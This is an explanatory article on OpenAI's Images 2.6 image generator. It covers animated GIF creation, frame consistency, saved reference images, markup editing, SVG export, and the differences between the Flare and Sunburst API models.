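# ChatGPT Images 2.6 and animated GIF creation

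## What did OpenAI release on 4 November 2026?

On 4 November 2026, OpenAI, the American company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, released an image generator called Images 2.6. Users describe a picture in words, or supply a photo or a rough drawing, and get back a finished image, which they can change with further requests. Its new ability to make short animated GIFs on request, as well as still pictures, drew the technology press's attention. A GIF is an image file that can hold several stills, or frames, and play them in a loop without sound. Most people know the format from group chats, where they might reply with a loop of somebody rolling their eyes. Oberoi (2026), in *ChatGPT finally adds the image tool the internet has been waiting for*, admits to having relied on Giphy and Tenor, two large collections of ready-made GIFs, for such replies.

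According to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), the new version is available in ChatGPT, Codex, and the API. Most people will use it in ChatGPT. In Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, someone building a website can use it to make icons or pictures. The API lets developers offer image generation in their own software, under their own name. API customers choose between GPT-Image-2.6 Flare, which OpenAI built for speed, and GPT-Image-2.6 Sunburst, which favors detail and consistency across edits. ChatGPT users have a free account or a monthly plan, while OpenAI bills API customers by the token, the unit in which a model processes text and images.

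The release has five main additions:

- ChatGPT can turn a prompt, a sketch or a photo into a GIF, and Oberoi reports that users can edit single frames and set the playback speed anywhere from half to double.
- A user can save a reference image, a picture that shows the model what a person, product or style should look like, and stop uploading it again for every edit.
- Images 2.6 can export a picture as an SVG, a format that stores shapes and curves instead of a grid of colored dots, so that a logo stays sharp at any size.
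- Generation is 50% faster than before, by OpenAI's own measure.
- Developers get new controls for creating and editing images through the API.

TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new Images 2.6 update can bring your photos to life*, which Graham Barlow wrote the day after the launch, treats the release as a "0.1 upgrade" with only two new features, GIFs and the saved reference image. OpenAI emphasizes speed and control over editing. It gives commercial examples of GIFs, an animated brand mascot and a product shot turned into a loop, whereas Barlow animated a cat. OpenAI has made video before with Sora, which it has since closed, but the GIF maker belongs to the still-image line, and most of Images 2.6 continues work that OpenAI began there.

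### From GPT-4o to Images 2.6

That line starts in March 2025, when OpenAI built image generation into GPT-4o, then one of ChatGPT's models. ChatGPT could already use Dall-E, OpenAI's older image generator. According to the CNET article *ChatGPT's GPUs are melting as people make Studio Ghibli-esque AI images*, the new system was meant for work images such as infographics and diagrams, with better lettering to make them usable. But many people used it to imitate the style of the Japanese animation house Studio Ghibli, and their images spread widely online.

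Demand for the image generator exceeded OpenAI's computing capacity. OpenAI first gave it to subscribers on Plus, a paid plan, and opened it to everyone on 1 April 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT’s updated image generator is now free for all*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "our GPUs are melting" (GPUs are the chips that run the models) and announced temporary limits on use. Free users were supposed to get three images a day, but the Tom's Guide reporter got one and was told to wait when asking for a second. The generator's viral success reportedly brought millions of new users to ChatGPT, according to Neowin's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Images 2.0 to rival Google's Nano Banana 2*, which dates the developers' version, gpt-image-1, to April 2025.

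OpenAI developed the next version while competing with Google, which had been releasing its own image generators, under the name Nano Banana, since September 2025. By December OpenAI was in what it called a "code red", and Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI releases new image model*, describes the release of 16 December as an answer to concerns that the company was falling behind its rivals. Developers know this version as gpt-image-1.5. Its main advance was in editing. OpenAI's *新しい ChatGPT Images が登場* (2025), the Japanese edition of the announcement, says the model changes only what the user asks it to change, preserving lighting, composition and a person's appearance across successive edits. The company also claimed that generation was up to four times faster. This time it made the new model available to all users and in the API from the first day.

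Images 2.0 followed on 21 April 2026, according to the date on OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.0* (2026). It can plan what a picture should contain and how its parts should fit together before drawing it, whereas an ordinary image generator goes straight from the prompt to the picture. It can also search the web while planning. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Images 2.0, Codex Labs developer training service* (2026) describes a demonstration in which OpenAI's engineers asked for an advertisement, and the system looked through the company's online shop and advertised the items then in stock. Planning the layout beforehand also lowers the risk of errors, so users have fewer corrections to request. The Decoder's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 is a breakthrough that could fundamentally reshape graphic generation* notes that Google's Nano Banana Pro already had the same core ability.

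Only paying customers could switch on these reasoning modes, but the other improvements did not depend on them. Images could now be up to 2,000 pixels wide, with aspect ratios from 3:1 to 1:3, and text in Japanese, Korean, Chinese, Hindi and Bengali came out better. One prompt could also produce a set of images with a consistent look, up to eight according to The Decoder and up to ten according to SiliconANGLE. Animation requires similar consistency, since the subject has to look the same in every frame.

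OpenAI's Images 2.5 update of 8 September 2026 focused on the tools around the model. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) describes Sketch, which opens when the user types "@Sketch" and lets them draw inside ChatGPT. Even a rough drawing can guide the final image. Users could also pin comments to the part of a picture they wanted changed, and share the prompt behind an image so that a friend could reuse it with their own photos. Templates for posters, merchandise and other common formats gave users a starting point. OpenAI's help page lists the templates under Images in ChatGPT's sidebar, and says ChatGPT may ask follow-up questions about details such as style before it creates an image.

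The September release also introduced the first versions of Flare and Sunburst, and Images 2.6 keeps both names. Their roles were the same then as they are now. OpenAI recommended GPT-Image-2.5 Flare as the default for most applications and Sunburst, which takes longer, for advertising campaigns and other work that needs tight control across edits.

Images 2.6 lets users save a reference photo of themselves for image editing in general. ChatGPT had introduced a narrower version of this feature a month earlier, for clothes and accessories only. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), shoppers in ChatGPT gained a "Try on" button on 1 October that shows a garment on their own body. It uses a selfie, which ChatGPT saves for the next time and which the user can replace or delete in the settings.

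OpenAI released Images 2.6 eight weeks after Images 2.5. The earlier gaps were longer, with eighteen weeks between the December 2025 version and Images 2.0, and twenty between 2.0 and 2.5. The short interval fits Barlow's view that 2.6 is a small step, at least for still pictures.

### Three billion images a week, then four

At its September launch, OpenAI reported usage of more than 3 billion images a week. In November it reported 4 billion a week, or about 570 million a day. Both figures come from OpenAI, and only the company can see the underlying traffic.

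Taken at face value, the two figures imply growth of up to a third in eight weeks, but they may not cover quite the same products. The September figure covers "ChatGPT Images and the GPT‑Image models in the API", in OpenAI's words, while the November one covers ChatGPT, Codex and the API. The earlier total may already have included Codex images under one of the other two headings, or OpenAI may have added them since, in which case part of the rise comes from the wider count. Use most likely did grow substantially, since Codex is a programming tool and would have to produce an enormous number of images to account for most of an extra billion a week. But these two figures aren't enough to calculate a precise growth rate.

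The figures also don't measure how many people use the tool, because one request can return several images and a company's software can send requests through the API automatically all day. The November figure doesn't measure the popularity of GIFs either, because OpenAI published it on the day the GIF maker came out.

### Who can use it

OpenAI announced Images 2.6 for users worldwide on all tiers, including the free tier. But the news site Decrypt reported the same day that most users did not have the GIF maker.

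The announcement of 4 November and Decrypt's report can both be right, because the announcement covered the accounts that would get Images 2.6 and Decrypt described those that had it that day. Oberoi describes the update as "rolling out" to ChatGPT and Codex on the web, on desktop and on mobile, and OpenAI often uses that term when it switches a feature on for some accounts before others. The ChatGPT release notes for the preceding weeks include several examples. GPT-6, a new model for ChatGPT, went to paying customers from 7 October and began to reach free accounts a day later. A feature for hiding private conversations was "rolling out gradually" from 20 October, and according to an entry on credit scores, some eligible users "may not see it right away".

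The gap had begun to close by 5 November, when TechRadar described the release as available on every subscription level and Barlow was already making GIFs. One reporter's account cannot show how far the rollout had reached ordinary users, especially free users. OpenAI did not announce any change of plan in the following days. OpenAI's *Mga note ng pag-release* (2026), the Filipino edition of its product release notes, covers a payment wallet, tools for businesses and the retirement of older voice modes between 10 and 13 November, but has no entry on Images.

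ChatGPT's plans differ in how many images a user can make, but OpenAI describes the differences without giving numbers. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Free Tier FAQ* says that free accounts can create images and that Plus has "higher rate limits". *ChatGPT Go Promotion India*, also from OpenAI, says that Go, a plan that builds on the free one, includes "extended access to image generation". Altman's 2025 figure of three images a day, still quoted as the free allowance, is no guide to Images 2.6 because it dates from the weeks when chips were overheating, four versions ago.

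Bonifacic (2026), in *ChatGPT*, a guide to the free plan for the technology site Engadget, reports that users have been able to send unlimited text messages since August 2026. This doesn't show that images are unlimited too, especially since they quickly exhausted OpenAI's capacity in 2025. The unstated image limit hardly matters to a free user who wants to animate a pet once, but it matters a good deal to one who expects to go through twenty versions of a mascot. The practical way to find the limit is to keep generating images until reaching it.

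## How does ChatGPT turn a prompt or a photo into a GIF?

ChatGPT users ask for a GIF in ordinary language, as they would for a still picture. Before Images 2.6, ChatGPT could help with GIFs indirectly, for instance by writing code, but its image generator could not produce one in a single step, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI上线Images 2.6* (2026), a Chinese news report on the launch.

### From a request to a finished loop

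OpenAI demonstrated the feature with a request for a GIF of a dancing cat. 凤凰网 reports that ChatGPT returned a short loop, which the user could speed up or slow down, view frame by frame, correct and share. For example, if the cat dances too slowly and its tail is missing in the fourth frame, the user can double the speed, open that frame and ask ChatGPT to put the tail back. The result is an ordinary GIF file, so it plays in a browser or messaging app without a video player.

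If the user provides only a prompt, the model determines what the cat looks like. A photo supplies most of those details, so the prompt only has to describe the movement and any changes. Barlow, writing for TechRadar, started from a photo of a pet cat called Chester and chose a Halloween theme. A sketch fixes the pose and layout, but the user still has to describe the colors, materials and style. For still pictures based on drawings, OpenAI's *GPT-Image-2.6 prompting guide* recommends asking the model to preserve the drawing's proportions and perspective and to add nothing new. That advice should matter even more for a GIF, because anything the model adds to one frame has to reappear in the others.

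The guide also includes a full GIF prompt, which describes a little monkey in a hooded coat standing in a snowy forest at dusk, holding a glowing paper lantern at chest height. The monkey slowly lifts the lantern, looks up, blinks, and lowers the lantern to where it started. The prompt also specifies a still camera, a lantern that stays in the monkey's hands, and a smooth loop. OpenAI ran this prompt on Sunburst, the more detailed of the two API models, and got nine frames of 512 by 512 pixels. Each frame stays on screen for 0.2 seconds, so the loop lasts 1.8 seconds.

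Most of the prompt's instructions about movement guard against a particular fault. The monkey returns to its starting pose so that the GIF can loop without a jump. The camera stays still so that the trees and cabin behind the monkey can look the same in every frame. Without the instruction about the monkey's hands, the lantern might float free in one frame and be held again in the next.

### What a GIF file contains

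A GIF file stores its frames and a delay for each one, which is how long the frame stays on screen. Delays are in hundredths of a second, so a frame that lasts 0.2 seconds has a delay of 20. Another setting makes the sequence repeat, either forever or a fixed number of times.

The length of a loop is the sum of its frame delays. Six frames at 0.2 seconds each make a loop of 1.2 seconds. Doubling the speed halves each delay to 0.1 seconds and the loop to 0.6 seconds. A speed control can therefore work by changing only the delays. The table shows the same calculation for longer GIFs at ChatGPT's slowest and fastest speeds.

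| Frames, at 0.2 seconds each | Normal speed | Double speed | Half speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.2 s | 0.6 s | 2.4 s |
| 9 | 1.8 s | 0.9 s | 3.6 s |
| 16 | 3.2 s | 1.6 s | 6.4 s |

Developers can request between two and 16 frames through the API. According to OpenAI's developer guide, *Image generation*, the default is nine frames at 200 milliseconds each, and developers can set the delay anywhere from 20 milliseconds to two seconds. OpenAI's technical reference page, *Create image*, gives a maximum of 655,350 milliseconds, or almost eleven minutes per frame. That is the largest delay a GIF file can record, because the format stores the delay in two bytes, as hundredths of a second. Developers would be safer planning around the two-second limit. These settings apply to the API, where OpenAI still calls GIF output a preview, and ChatGPT's GIF maker may use different ones.

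### What the format costs in smoothness, color and file size

At OpenAI's default setting, a GIF shows five frames a second, compared with 24 for cinema film. A developer could get close to film speed by shortening the delay between frames, but sixteen frames would then last only about two-thirds of a second. Slowing a default GIF to half speed leaves two and a half frames a second, which looks more like a slideshow than a moving picture.

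OpenAI set the limit of sixteen frames, and the GIF format allows far more. imgix's *Frame Generation*, the documentation for a service that turns video clips into animations, gives a default of five seconds at 15 frames a second, or 75 frames.

Each frame of a GIF is normally limited to 256 colors, whereas an ordinary digital photo can use about 16.7 million. A flat cartoon mascot still looks much the same within this limit, but the monkey scene is harder because the colors of its dusk sky and lantern glow change gradually. Software saving it as a GIF can reduce these gradients to visible bands or imitate the missing shades by scattering dots of the available colors. The dots look like grain, and if they fall differently in each frame, a patch of sky that should be still appears to shimmer.

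Transparency is also limited, because each pixel in a GIF is either fully visible or fully transparent, so soft edges and shadows don't blend into the background. OpenAI lists PNG, WebP and SVG, but not GIF, as formats for transparent backgrounds, so a GIF of a dancing mascot made for a web page may come with a background.

GIF files are also large for what they show. Before compression, a frame with a full palette takes up one byte per pixel. The nine frames of the monkey GIF therefore total about 2.4 megabytes, and doubling their width and height would bring that to 9.4 megabytes. Compression shrinks flat areas of color well but does much less for fur or snow. According to imgix, the newer animated WebP and AVIF formats offer full color in substantially smaller files. However, OpenAI's frame settings work only with GIF output, and developers can't adjust how strongly the API compresses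 a GIF. They can request fewer or smaller frames, or convert the finished file to another format, but conversion won't restore colors the GIF has lost.

### Why the frames are hard to match

Getting the pictures to match is harder than working within the format's limits, which are old and well understood. An image model fills in whatever the prompt leaves open, and can do so differently each time. Two separate requests for a tabby cat mid-dance will produce cats with different stripes and probably different floors. Readers would forgive small differences in a set of story illustrations, but in a GIF, each frame replaces the last in the same spot a fifth of a second later, so the viewer sees every difference as movement. A stripe that shifts by a few pixels appears to move along the cat's back.

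The model has to move the cat's legs by the right amount and in the right direction while keeping its markings, the lighting and the room the same. According to gen-ai.news' *ChatGPT can now turn text prompts and photos into animated GIFs* (2026), OpenAI says Images 2.6 is consistent enough for flipbook-style animation, in which the subject stays recognizable from frame to frame. This is a fairly modest claim, because a cat can stay recognizable even if its stripes flicker.

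There are two general ways to get matching frames out of an image model. One is to draw all the frames as panels of a single large picture, then cut it up. Many image models relate each part of a picture to every other part as they generate it, which is how the two sleeves of a shirt come out in the same fabric. The same process can give the cat in the fourth panel the markings of the cat in the first. But the panels share one canvas, so more frames mean less detail in each. The model also has to place the cat and the floor at exactly the same spot in every panel, or the scene will wobble when the panels play in sequence.

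The other way is to generate the frames one at a time, giving the model a reference image with each request. Every frame can then use the full resolution. But if the reference is always the previous frame, small errors accumulate. A collar that comes out slightly too orange in the second frame carries over into the third, and by the ninth it may be red. Using one fixed master picture as the reference for every frame prevents this, but that picture doesn't show where the cat's paw was in the previous frame, so the prompt has to describe each pose.

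Game developers had run into these difficulties with OpenAI's models before the GIF maker existed. They use sprite sheets, which are grids of pictures showing one character in the successive poses of a walk or a jump. *Developing sprite sheets with gpt-image-2*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, gives advice on making them with the model behind Images 2.0. It warns that the model may take "left leg" to mean the leg on the left of the screen instead of the character's own left leg. That mistake can ruin a walk sequence, where the legs alternate. If it keeps happening, the thread suggests adopting the model's reading, which would mean naming the legs by their position on the screen. It also suggests repeating the same prompt two or three times if the model hallucinates, or makes things up.

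The thread generally recommends working frame by frame over generating a full sheet at once. For those who prefer a full sheet, it suggests generating one and then refining individual frames. It also says that reference images work best when they clearly show the body's structure, with visible joints and shadows, like a mannequin. In pixel art and low-resolution pictures, it can be unclear which leg is in front. For animating a person or an animal from a photo, it helps to choose one that shows all the limbs.

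A later post in *Developing sprite sheets with gpt-image-2* says GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst had become much better at walking animations. These are individual users' impressions, not measurements, but they suggest that much of the improvement came before version 2.6.

### What OpenAI has disclosed about its method

OpenAI's developer documentation describes the inputs and outputs of a GIF request but not how the model makes the frames. It doesn't say whether the model draws them together or one after another, or whether it learned from video during training. For SVG files, by contrast, OpenAI states that the API first creates an ordinary reference image and then produces the SVG from it.

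The published limits suggest that the frames may share a single canvas. The number of frames, their size and the number of animations in a request must all fit within one total pixel budget, so a developer who asks for more frames may have to accept smaller ones. The example GIF is also consistent with a shared canvas. Each of its frames has 262,144 pixels, well below the 655,360 that OpenAI requires for a still picture. But nine such frames, the default number, would form a three-by-three grid of 1536 by 1536 pixels, and sixteen, the maximum, would form a four-by-four grid of 2048 by 2048 pixels. Both are permitted sizes for a still.

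This makes a shared canvas plausible, but there are other explanations. Developers can also ask for seven or eleven frames, which don't fill a neat grid. Several animations in one request share the same budget, so it may exist only to limit the computing power used per request. Such a limit would also be consistent with frame-by-frame generation.

### How a video model differs

A video model is trained on clips, so it learns how things change over time as well as how they look. Its training data includes many examples of a cat jumping and landing, with the timing intact. A model trained only on stills may have had just as many pictures of cats in mid-air, but they don't show how long a jump takes or where the cat will be a fifth of a second later. The model has to infer the sequence of poses from the prompt and from what it has learned about bodies in general.

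Video models also generate many more frames, so each one differs only slightly from the last. This is why one contributor to *Developing sprite sheets with gpt-image-2* had given up on animating with an image model. The developer instead creates a character as a still picture, has a video model animate it, and extracts frames from the clip, discarding the weaker ones until 12 to 24 remain. The developer reports very good consistency, but the method takes several tools and some manual sorting, whereas ChatGPT needs one request.

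### Faults to expect, and what users can do about them

A jump at the loop point is the easiest fault to predict. The change from the last frame back to the first takes no longer than any other change, so the last frame has to be one small step away from the first. If the monkey still has its lantern raised in the ninth frame, the lantern will drop instantly to chest height every 1.8 seconds. The last frame shouldn't be an exact copy of the first, because the pose would stay on screen for twice as long and the motion would seem to pause. Movements that naturally repeat, such as waving, nodding or dancing, suit the format best. If a cat walks out through a door, the GIF has to either jump back to the start or show the cat returning.

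Movement looks jerky because the GIF has so few frames. The monkey has to raise its lantern, look up, blink and lower the lantern again in nine frames, which leaves perhaps three or four for the raising. A real blink lasts a few tenths of a second, so it gets one or two frames. Developers can ask for more frames with shorter delays. Sixteen frames at 110 milliseconds make a loop of 1.76 seconds, almost the same length as the original, but show nine frames a second instead of five. This takes nearly twice as many pixels in total, so the frames may have to be smaller and the file will usually be larger. A simpler movement is often a better fix, and ChatGPT users can ask for one just by rewording the prompt.

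Small details may also change from frame to frame. OpenAI acknowledges that its image models sometimes fail to keep recurring characters and brand elements consistent across separate generations, and can still have trouble placing text and rendering it clearly. Text is a particular risk in an animated product shot because the label has to be correct in every frame. If each frame had a 95% chance of a correct label, independently of the others, all nine would be correct only 63% of the time. Frames that the model draws together aren't independent, so the real odds may well be better, but the risk still grows with the number of frames. Stripes, fingers and jewelry are at risk for the same reason.

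Editing a single frame can fix a fault in it, but can also introduce a new one, because the edited frame is newly generated and has to match the older frames on either side. If the edit restores the cat's tail but also brightens the room a little, the GIF will flash once in every loop. For edits in general, OpenAI recommends asking for one change at a time and listing everything that must stay the same. If part of a picture must stay identical down to the pixel, it advises pasting the edited portion into the original, which requires separate editing software.

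If a fault runs through the whole GIF, such as a collar in the wrong color, every frame would need the same correction, and each correction could introduce a mismatch. Starting again with a clearer prompt is usually less work, although the new GIF will differ from the old one in other ways. Developers also can't use a mask, a marked area that guides where the model makes changes, when they request a GIF. To animate only the steam above a cup of coffee, they have to say in the prompt that the cup and table should stay still, then check that they do in every frame.

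## How do saved reference images, marked-up edits and SVG export work?

Still pictures are easier to control than GIFs. Users can mark the part of a picture they want changed and reuse a saved reference image in later conversations. Developers can also generate pictures as SVG files.

### Saving a reference image

Saved reference images spare users repeated uploads, and TechRadar's Graham Barlow suggests they could be more useful than the GIF maker in the long run. *How to save your logo in ChatGPT so every graphic matches* (Komando, 2026) describes a one-minute setup that lets ChatGPT remember a photo by name.

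Suppose a bakery has a mascot, an owl called Pip who wears a blue apron. The owner uploads the best picture of Pip and asks ChatGPT to save it under that name. A week later, in a new conversation, the owner asks for a poster of Pip carrying a tray of buns, and in a third conversation, for a thank-you card with Pip asleep on a sack of flour. Each time, the owner only has to mention Pip by name, and ChatGPT can use the saved picture as its reference.

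The poster and the card then both start from the original, so if the apron comes out slightly green on the poster, the tint won't carry over to the card.

Otherwise, a saved picture works like an upload. The model uses it as a guide to draw Pip again, so there is no obvious reason to expect a closer likeness than from uploading the same file each time. If the saved picture shows Pip only from the front, two requests for a back view may still produce two different tails, so a reference showing several sides should help.

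The model sometimes changes even details that the reference shows clearly. In *How to preserve images during edits?*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user describes giving ChatGPT a screenshot of a place in a game and asking for a higher-quality version with the same camera angle, proportions and furniture. ChatGPT often reinterpreted the scene, and the user requested and received a refund. That complaint predates Images 2.5, which did "a much better job" of preserving the likeness of people and pets in early tests for Axios' *Hands on with ChatGPT's new image editor* (2026).

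Small changes are acceptable in a mascot but not in a logo. Komando offers a prompt for keeping a logo intact but still tells readers to check the result before printing. A safer method is to ask ChatGPT to leave a blank space for the logo, then add the real one with other software.

Developers can do something similar through the API. One of OpenAI's two interfaces for image generation accepts file IDs, so a developer can upload a picture once and reuse it by ID. A request can also include several references, and one of OpenAI's examples combines four product photos into a picture of a gift basket. OpenAI recommends numbering the references and giving each one a purpose, such as subject, clothing or background. Otherwise the model may copy the background from a photo supplied only to show a coat.

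### Storage, deletion and training

OpenAI's general rules for files and images predate Images 2.6, but they are a reasonable guide to how ChatGPT stores saved images, although the new feature may have its own rules. OpenAI's help page on file storage limits each image to 20 MB. Free accounts have 500 MB of storage in the Library, where ChatGPT keeps a user's files. Go accounts have 4 GB, Plus and Business accounts 20 GB, and Pro accounts 100 GB. A free account can therefore hold 25 images of the maximum size, enough for a mascot and a few products. ChatGPT doesn't save files that a user uploads in a Temporary Chat, so a user can't set up a reference for later there.

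ChatGPT automatically saves the pictures it generates. According to OpenAI's *Images in ChatGPT*, deleting a picture requires deleting the conversation that produced it, so the bakery's owner couldn't get rid of a bad drawing of Pip without losing everything else in that conversation. The October 2026 version of the page doesn't cover saved references. Someone who wants to remove a photo completely should check the saved references, the Library and any conversations that used it.

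OpenAI may keep a deleted chat if it has already removed identifying details and separated the chat from the user's account, or if it must keep the chat for security or legal reasons.

OpenAI refers users to their settings and data controls for how it uses saved files. ChatGPT's data controls have long included a switch that stops OpenAI from training its models on a user's content, and anyone who saves personal photos should check it. When memory, a separate setting, is on, ChatGPT may use files and chats to remember details about the user.

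A saved photo of a face is more sensitive than a saved cartoon owl, especially if it shows a friend who never agreed to the upload. Teenagers using ChatGPT for Teens may see a reminder before some uploads not to share sensitive personal information. OpenAI says the reminder doesn't mean that a parent can see their images.

### Marking the part to change

Most of ChatGPT's tools for marking a picture predate Images 2.6. TechRadar's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 is out* reports that an editing toolbar began to appear in August 2026, before OpenAI had announced it. Its Comment tool lets a user click on an object and type an instruction such as "change this to blue", which ChatGPT carries out when the user presses Send. To remove an unwanted object, the user brushes roughly over it with Erase. Markup lets the user draw on the picture, and two other buttons remove the background and change the picture's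 shape. Users can also highlight an area with a selection tool before describing the edit.

Sketch lets the user start a picture by drawing with a finger or a mouse, confirming the drawing and adding instructions. OpenAI's example turns a sketch of a house into a watercolor of a red house among trees. TechRadar compared the tool to Microsoft Paint in 1995 but found it good enough for a quick sketch.

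Other parts of the picture can change even when you mark only one region to edit. The image model generates a new picture with the old one as a guide, unlike a brush in an ordinary photo editor, which changes only the pixels it touches. If the bakery's owner asks for a red apron, the model also redraws Pip's feathers, the tray and the wall behind them. Most of this may look identical, but a feather can change shape or a shelf can move slightly.

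Some edits should also change the image outside the marked region. For example, a new red apron should have a faint reflection in a shiny metal tray, or it can look pasted on. But a model that can make these adjustments can also change things that should have stayed the same.

A mark mainly shows the model which object the user means. If there are four cups on the table, "Make the cup blue" is ambiguous unless the user circles one. OpenAI says the model may not follow the exact shape of a mask supplied by a developer. Edits in ChatGPT may also extend beyond the highlighted area, and OpenAI advises users to name the area in the prompt as well.

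Errors can build up over several edits. At the launch of Images 2.5, OpenAI said that earlier changes were more likely to survive later ones and that image quality no longer got worse over time. But OpenAI's *GPT Image 2.5 prompting guide* warns that repeated edits can still change details the user meant to keep. ChatGPT saves each edit as a separate version, so if the fourth edit spoils Pip's face, the owner can return to the third instead of asking for a repair. Switching quickly between two versions helps reveal unwanted changes, because anything that has moved will seem to jump.

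### Markup in the API

Developers can now build this kind of editing into their own software. They send the original picture, a transparent PNG that contains only the marks, and a prompt that explains them. In OpenAI's example, the picture is a photo of a kitchen table and the mark is a red circle around a striped vase. The prompt is to make the vase cobalt blue, keep its shape and everything else in the kitchen the same, and remove the circle from the finished photo.

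Both Flare and Sunburst made the vase blue, kept the dried stems in it and removed the circle. OpenAI tells developers to compare the rest of each picture with the original, so it doesn't promise that nothing else changed, even in its own demonstration.

The two files must have the same width and height, so the circle falls in the right place. The developer must also keep the marks separate from the photo. If a request includes several pictures, the marks apply only to the first and the others serve as references. Markup is more flexible than a mask because it can include a sketch. A developer could let customers draw a hat on Pip's head, which would show the model where the hat goes and roughly what shape it should be. A request can't combine markup with a mask. OpenAI supports markup only in its Image API, so developers who use the conversational Responses API have to use a mask instead.

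The 2.6 models also have a complexity setting, which controls how much they plan before drawing. The default is high, but OpenAI recommends starting with low when changing a single detail, because more planning can introduce unwanted changes.

### Shapes instead of pixels

If an ordinary logo 100 pixels wide has to fill a shop sign, software must spread those pixels over a much larger area, and the edges become blurred or jagged. An SVG avoids this because it contains drawing instructions, as in this small example, which works inside a web page:

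```svg
<svg viewBox="0 0 100 100">
  <circle cx="50" cy="50" r="40" fill="gold"/>
  <rect x="25" y="45" width="50" height="10" fill="brown"/>
</svg>
```

The first line sets up a square canvas of 100 by 100 units. The second draws a gold circle with a radius of 40 units around the center, and the third puts a brown bar across the middle. The browser calculates the pixels each time it displays the picture, so the circle has a clean edge on both a phone and a billboard. Changing "gold" to "navy" recolors the circle and leaves the bar unchanged, which an image model can't guarantee. The code for the whole picture is about 140 characters long.

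SVG suits logos, icons and simple diagrams because they consist of a few clear shapes. OpenAI's example is a logo for a fictional bakery, Field & Flour, with a prompt that asks for a strong silhouette, few lines and preferably no gradients. SVG suits photographs badly because they contain too much fine detail. A cat's fur, for example, has thousands of slightly different hairs and shades, so an SVG of it would have to be enormous or turn the fur into flat patches of color. Diagram labels are worth checking after export because they may have become outlines, and text must still be text to be corrected by typing.

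### Where SVG export works, and how the API makes the file

SVG export is available in the API but apparently not in ChatGPT's image tools. OpenAI's instructions are for developers, who select SVG as the output format in a request. TechRadar, which covered the release from a ChatGPT user's point of view, did not list SVG export among the new features. ChatGPT can write SVG code as text, but that doesn't involve the image generator.

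The API first generates an ordinary picture and then converts it to SVG, rather than drawing the shapes directly from the prompt. OpenAI bills this conversion at the rate of what it calls an authoring model, which suggests that a model writes the SVG code, much as a language model writes a computer program. Conventional tracing software follows the borders between colors and converts them into curves, which can turn a simple circle into a long, irregular outline. A model that recognizes the circle could write it in one line, as in the example above. OpenAI doesn't say whether the authoring model also uses tracing software.

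Either of the two steps can introduce errors. The reference picture may be wrong, or the SVG may simplify it too much. The API's quality setting applies only to the reference, so raising it won't necessarily produce cleaner shapes in the SVG. The finished file can't contain scripts, which makes it safer to put on a website, since SVG files from elsewhere can carry code. It also can't contain embedded photos, so the API can't just wrap a pixel picture in an SVG file and leave it as blurry as before.

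The API can produce an SVG only when it generates a new picture, not when it edits an existing one. This is the main limitation, and it affects people who already have a logo or mascot. The bakery's developer can ask for an SVG of an owl in a blue apron, but can't send in the approved picture of Pip and get the same owl back as shapes. The developer also has to convert an SVG to pixels before submitting it for further editing. Tracing software or a human designer is still the better choice for a mascot that customers already know.

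## How do the Flare and Sunburst API models differ, and what do they cost?

Each API request must name a model, either `gpt-image-2.6-flare` or `gpt-image-2.6-sunburst`. OpenAI describes Sunburst, which produces more detailed images, as the base model and Flare as a smaller one. A smaller model generally does less computation per image, which would explain Flare's speed.

Both models accept text and pictures and can return PNG, JPEG, WebP and GIF files. They can also return SVG files for new pictures. Requests go to one of two web addresses, called endpoints. `v1/images/generations` makes a picture from a prompt alone, while `v1/images/edits` also takes one or more existing pictures.

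The two models take the same kinds of request, so a developer can switch between them by changing one word. OpenAI suggests that anyone satisfied with Sunburst's results try the same prompts, references and settings on Flare, which is faster and may be good enough.

### What changed from the September models

In September, OpenAI rated 2.5 Flare's picture quality as comparable to that of GPT-Image-2, the API model behind Images 2.0, and 2.5 Sunburst's as higher. The 2.6 models add the complexity setting, SVG files and GIFs. Markup is a weaker reason to upgrade because the 2.5 models support it too. OpenAI calls sizes above 2560 by 1440 pixels experimental on the 2.5 models, but not on 2.6. The upper limit is about 8.3 million pixels, enough for a 4K screen.

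The September models were still available in early December 2026, and OpenAI's developer guide still used them in most of its code examples. However, OpenAI may not keep them available for long. It shut down gpt-image-1 on 23 October 2026, a year and a half after its release, and gpt-image-1.5 is also no longer available, less than a year after it came out.

Developers switching models should therefore save some of the old model's images while they can, including difficult edits and images with exact text. OpenAI recommends running the same requests on the new model with complexity left at its default, then changing one setting at a time. It also advises moving a small share of real traffic first.

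### Quality and complexity

Quality controls how much visual detail the model can render, such as the weave of a cloth or small lettering. The options are low, medium, high, xhigh and max, plus auto, which leaves the choice to the model. Complexity, the planning setting, can be low, medium or high, and defaults to high.

For example, if every price on a café menu is in the right place but too blurred to read, the developer should try a higher quality setting. If the lettering is sharp but the price of the soup is next to the cake, the model has laid out the page badly, and more complexity or a clearer prompt may help.

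OpenAI demonstrates complexity with a paper-cut illustration of a football team celebrating in a stadium. The prompt left the trophy, uniforms and lettering open, and Sunburst made one picture at each complexity level, all at medium quality. At low complexity, the trophy has a crown. At medium, it has a laurel wreath, and crests appear on the shirts. Both pictures have a large banner in front of the team. At high complexity, the sign is in the stands and only the players are in the foreground.

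The high-complexity picture sounds better composed, but with only one picture per level, some of the differences may be due to chance. A developer could test whether complexity matters for a particular job by running each level several times.

OpenAI warns that higher complexity can also slow the model down, which is another reason to start small edits at low. High complexity is more useful for dense text, complicated layouts and pictures where objects must relate to each other correctly. High may make little visible difference if the prompt already specifies the layout, text and style. OpenAI doesn't recommend medium for any particular use, but it is sensible to try when high is too slow.

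### A quick icon and a dense poster

Suppose the bakery from the previous section needs a croissant icon for the order button on its website. Flare is the better starting point, with both quality and complexity set to low. The icon has one object and no text, so it needs little planning, and the owner will probably want to see several versions quickly. The developer can ask for several in one request and set a transparent background. Once the owner picks a design, the developer can make the final version at medium quality, the setting OpenAI used for its own sample logo.

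The API can't produce the icon at its final size. The smallest square it can make is 816 by 816 pixels because stills have a minimum pixel count, so the developer has to shrink the result to fit the button. An SVG would avoid that, but each SVG request returns only one design.

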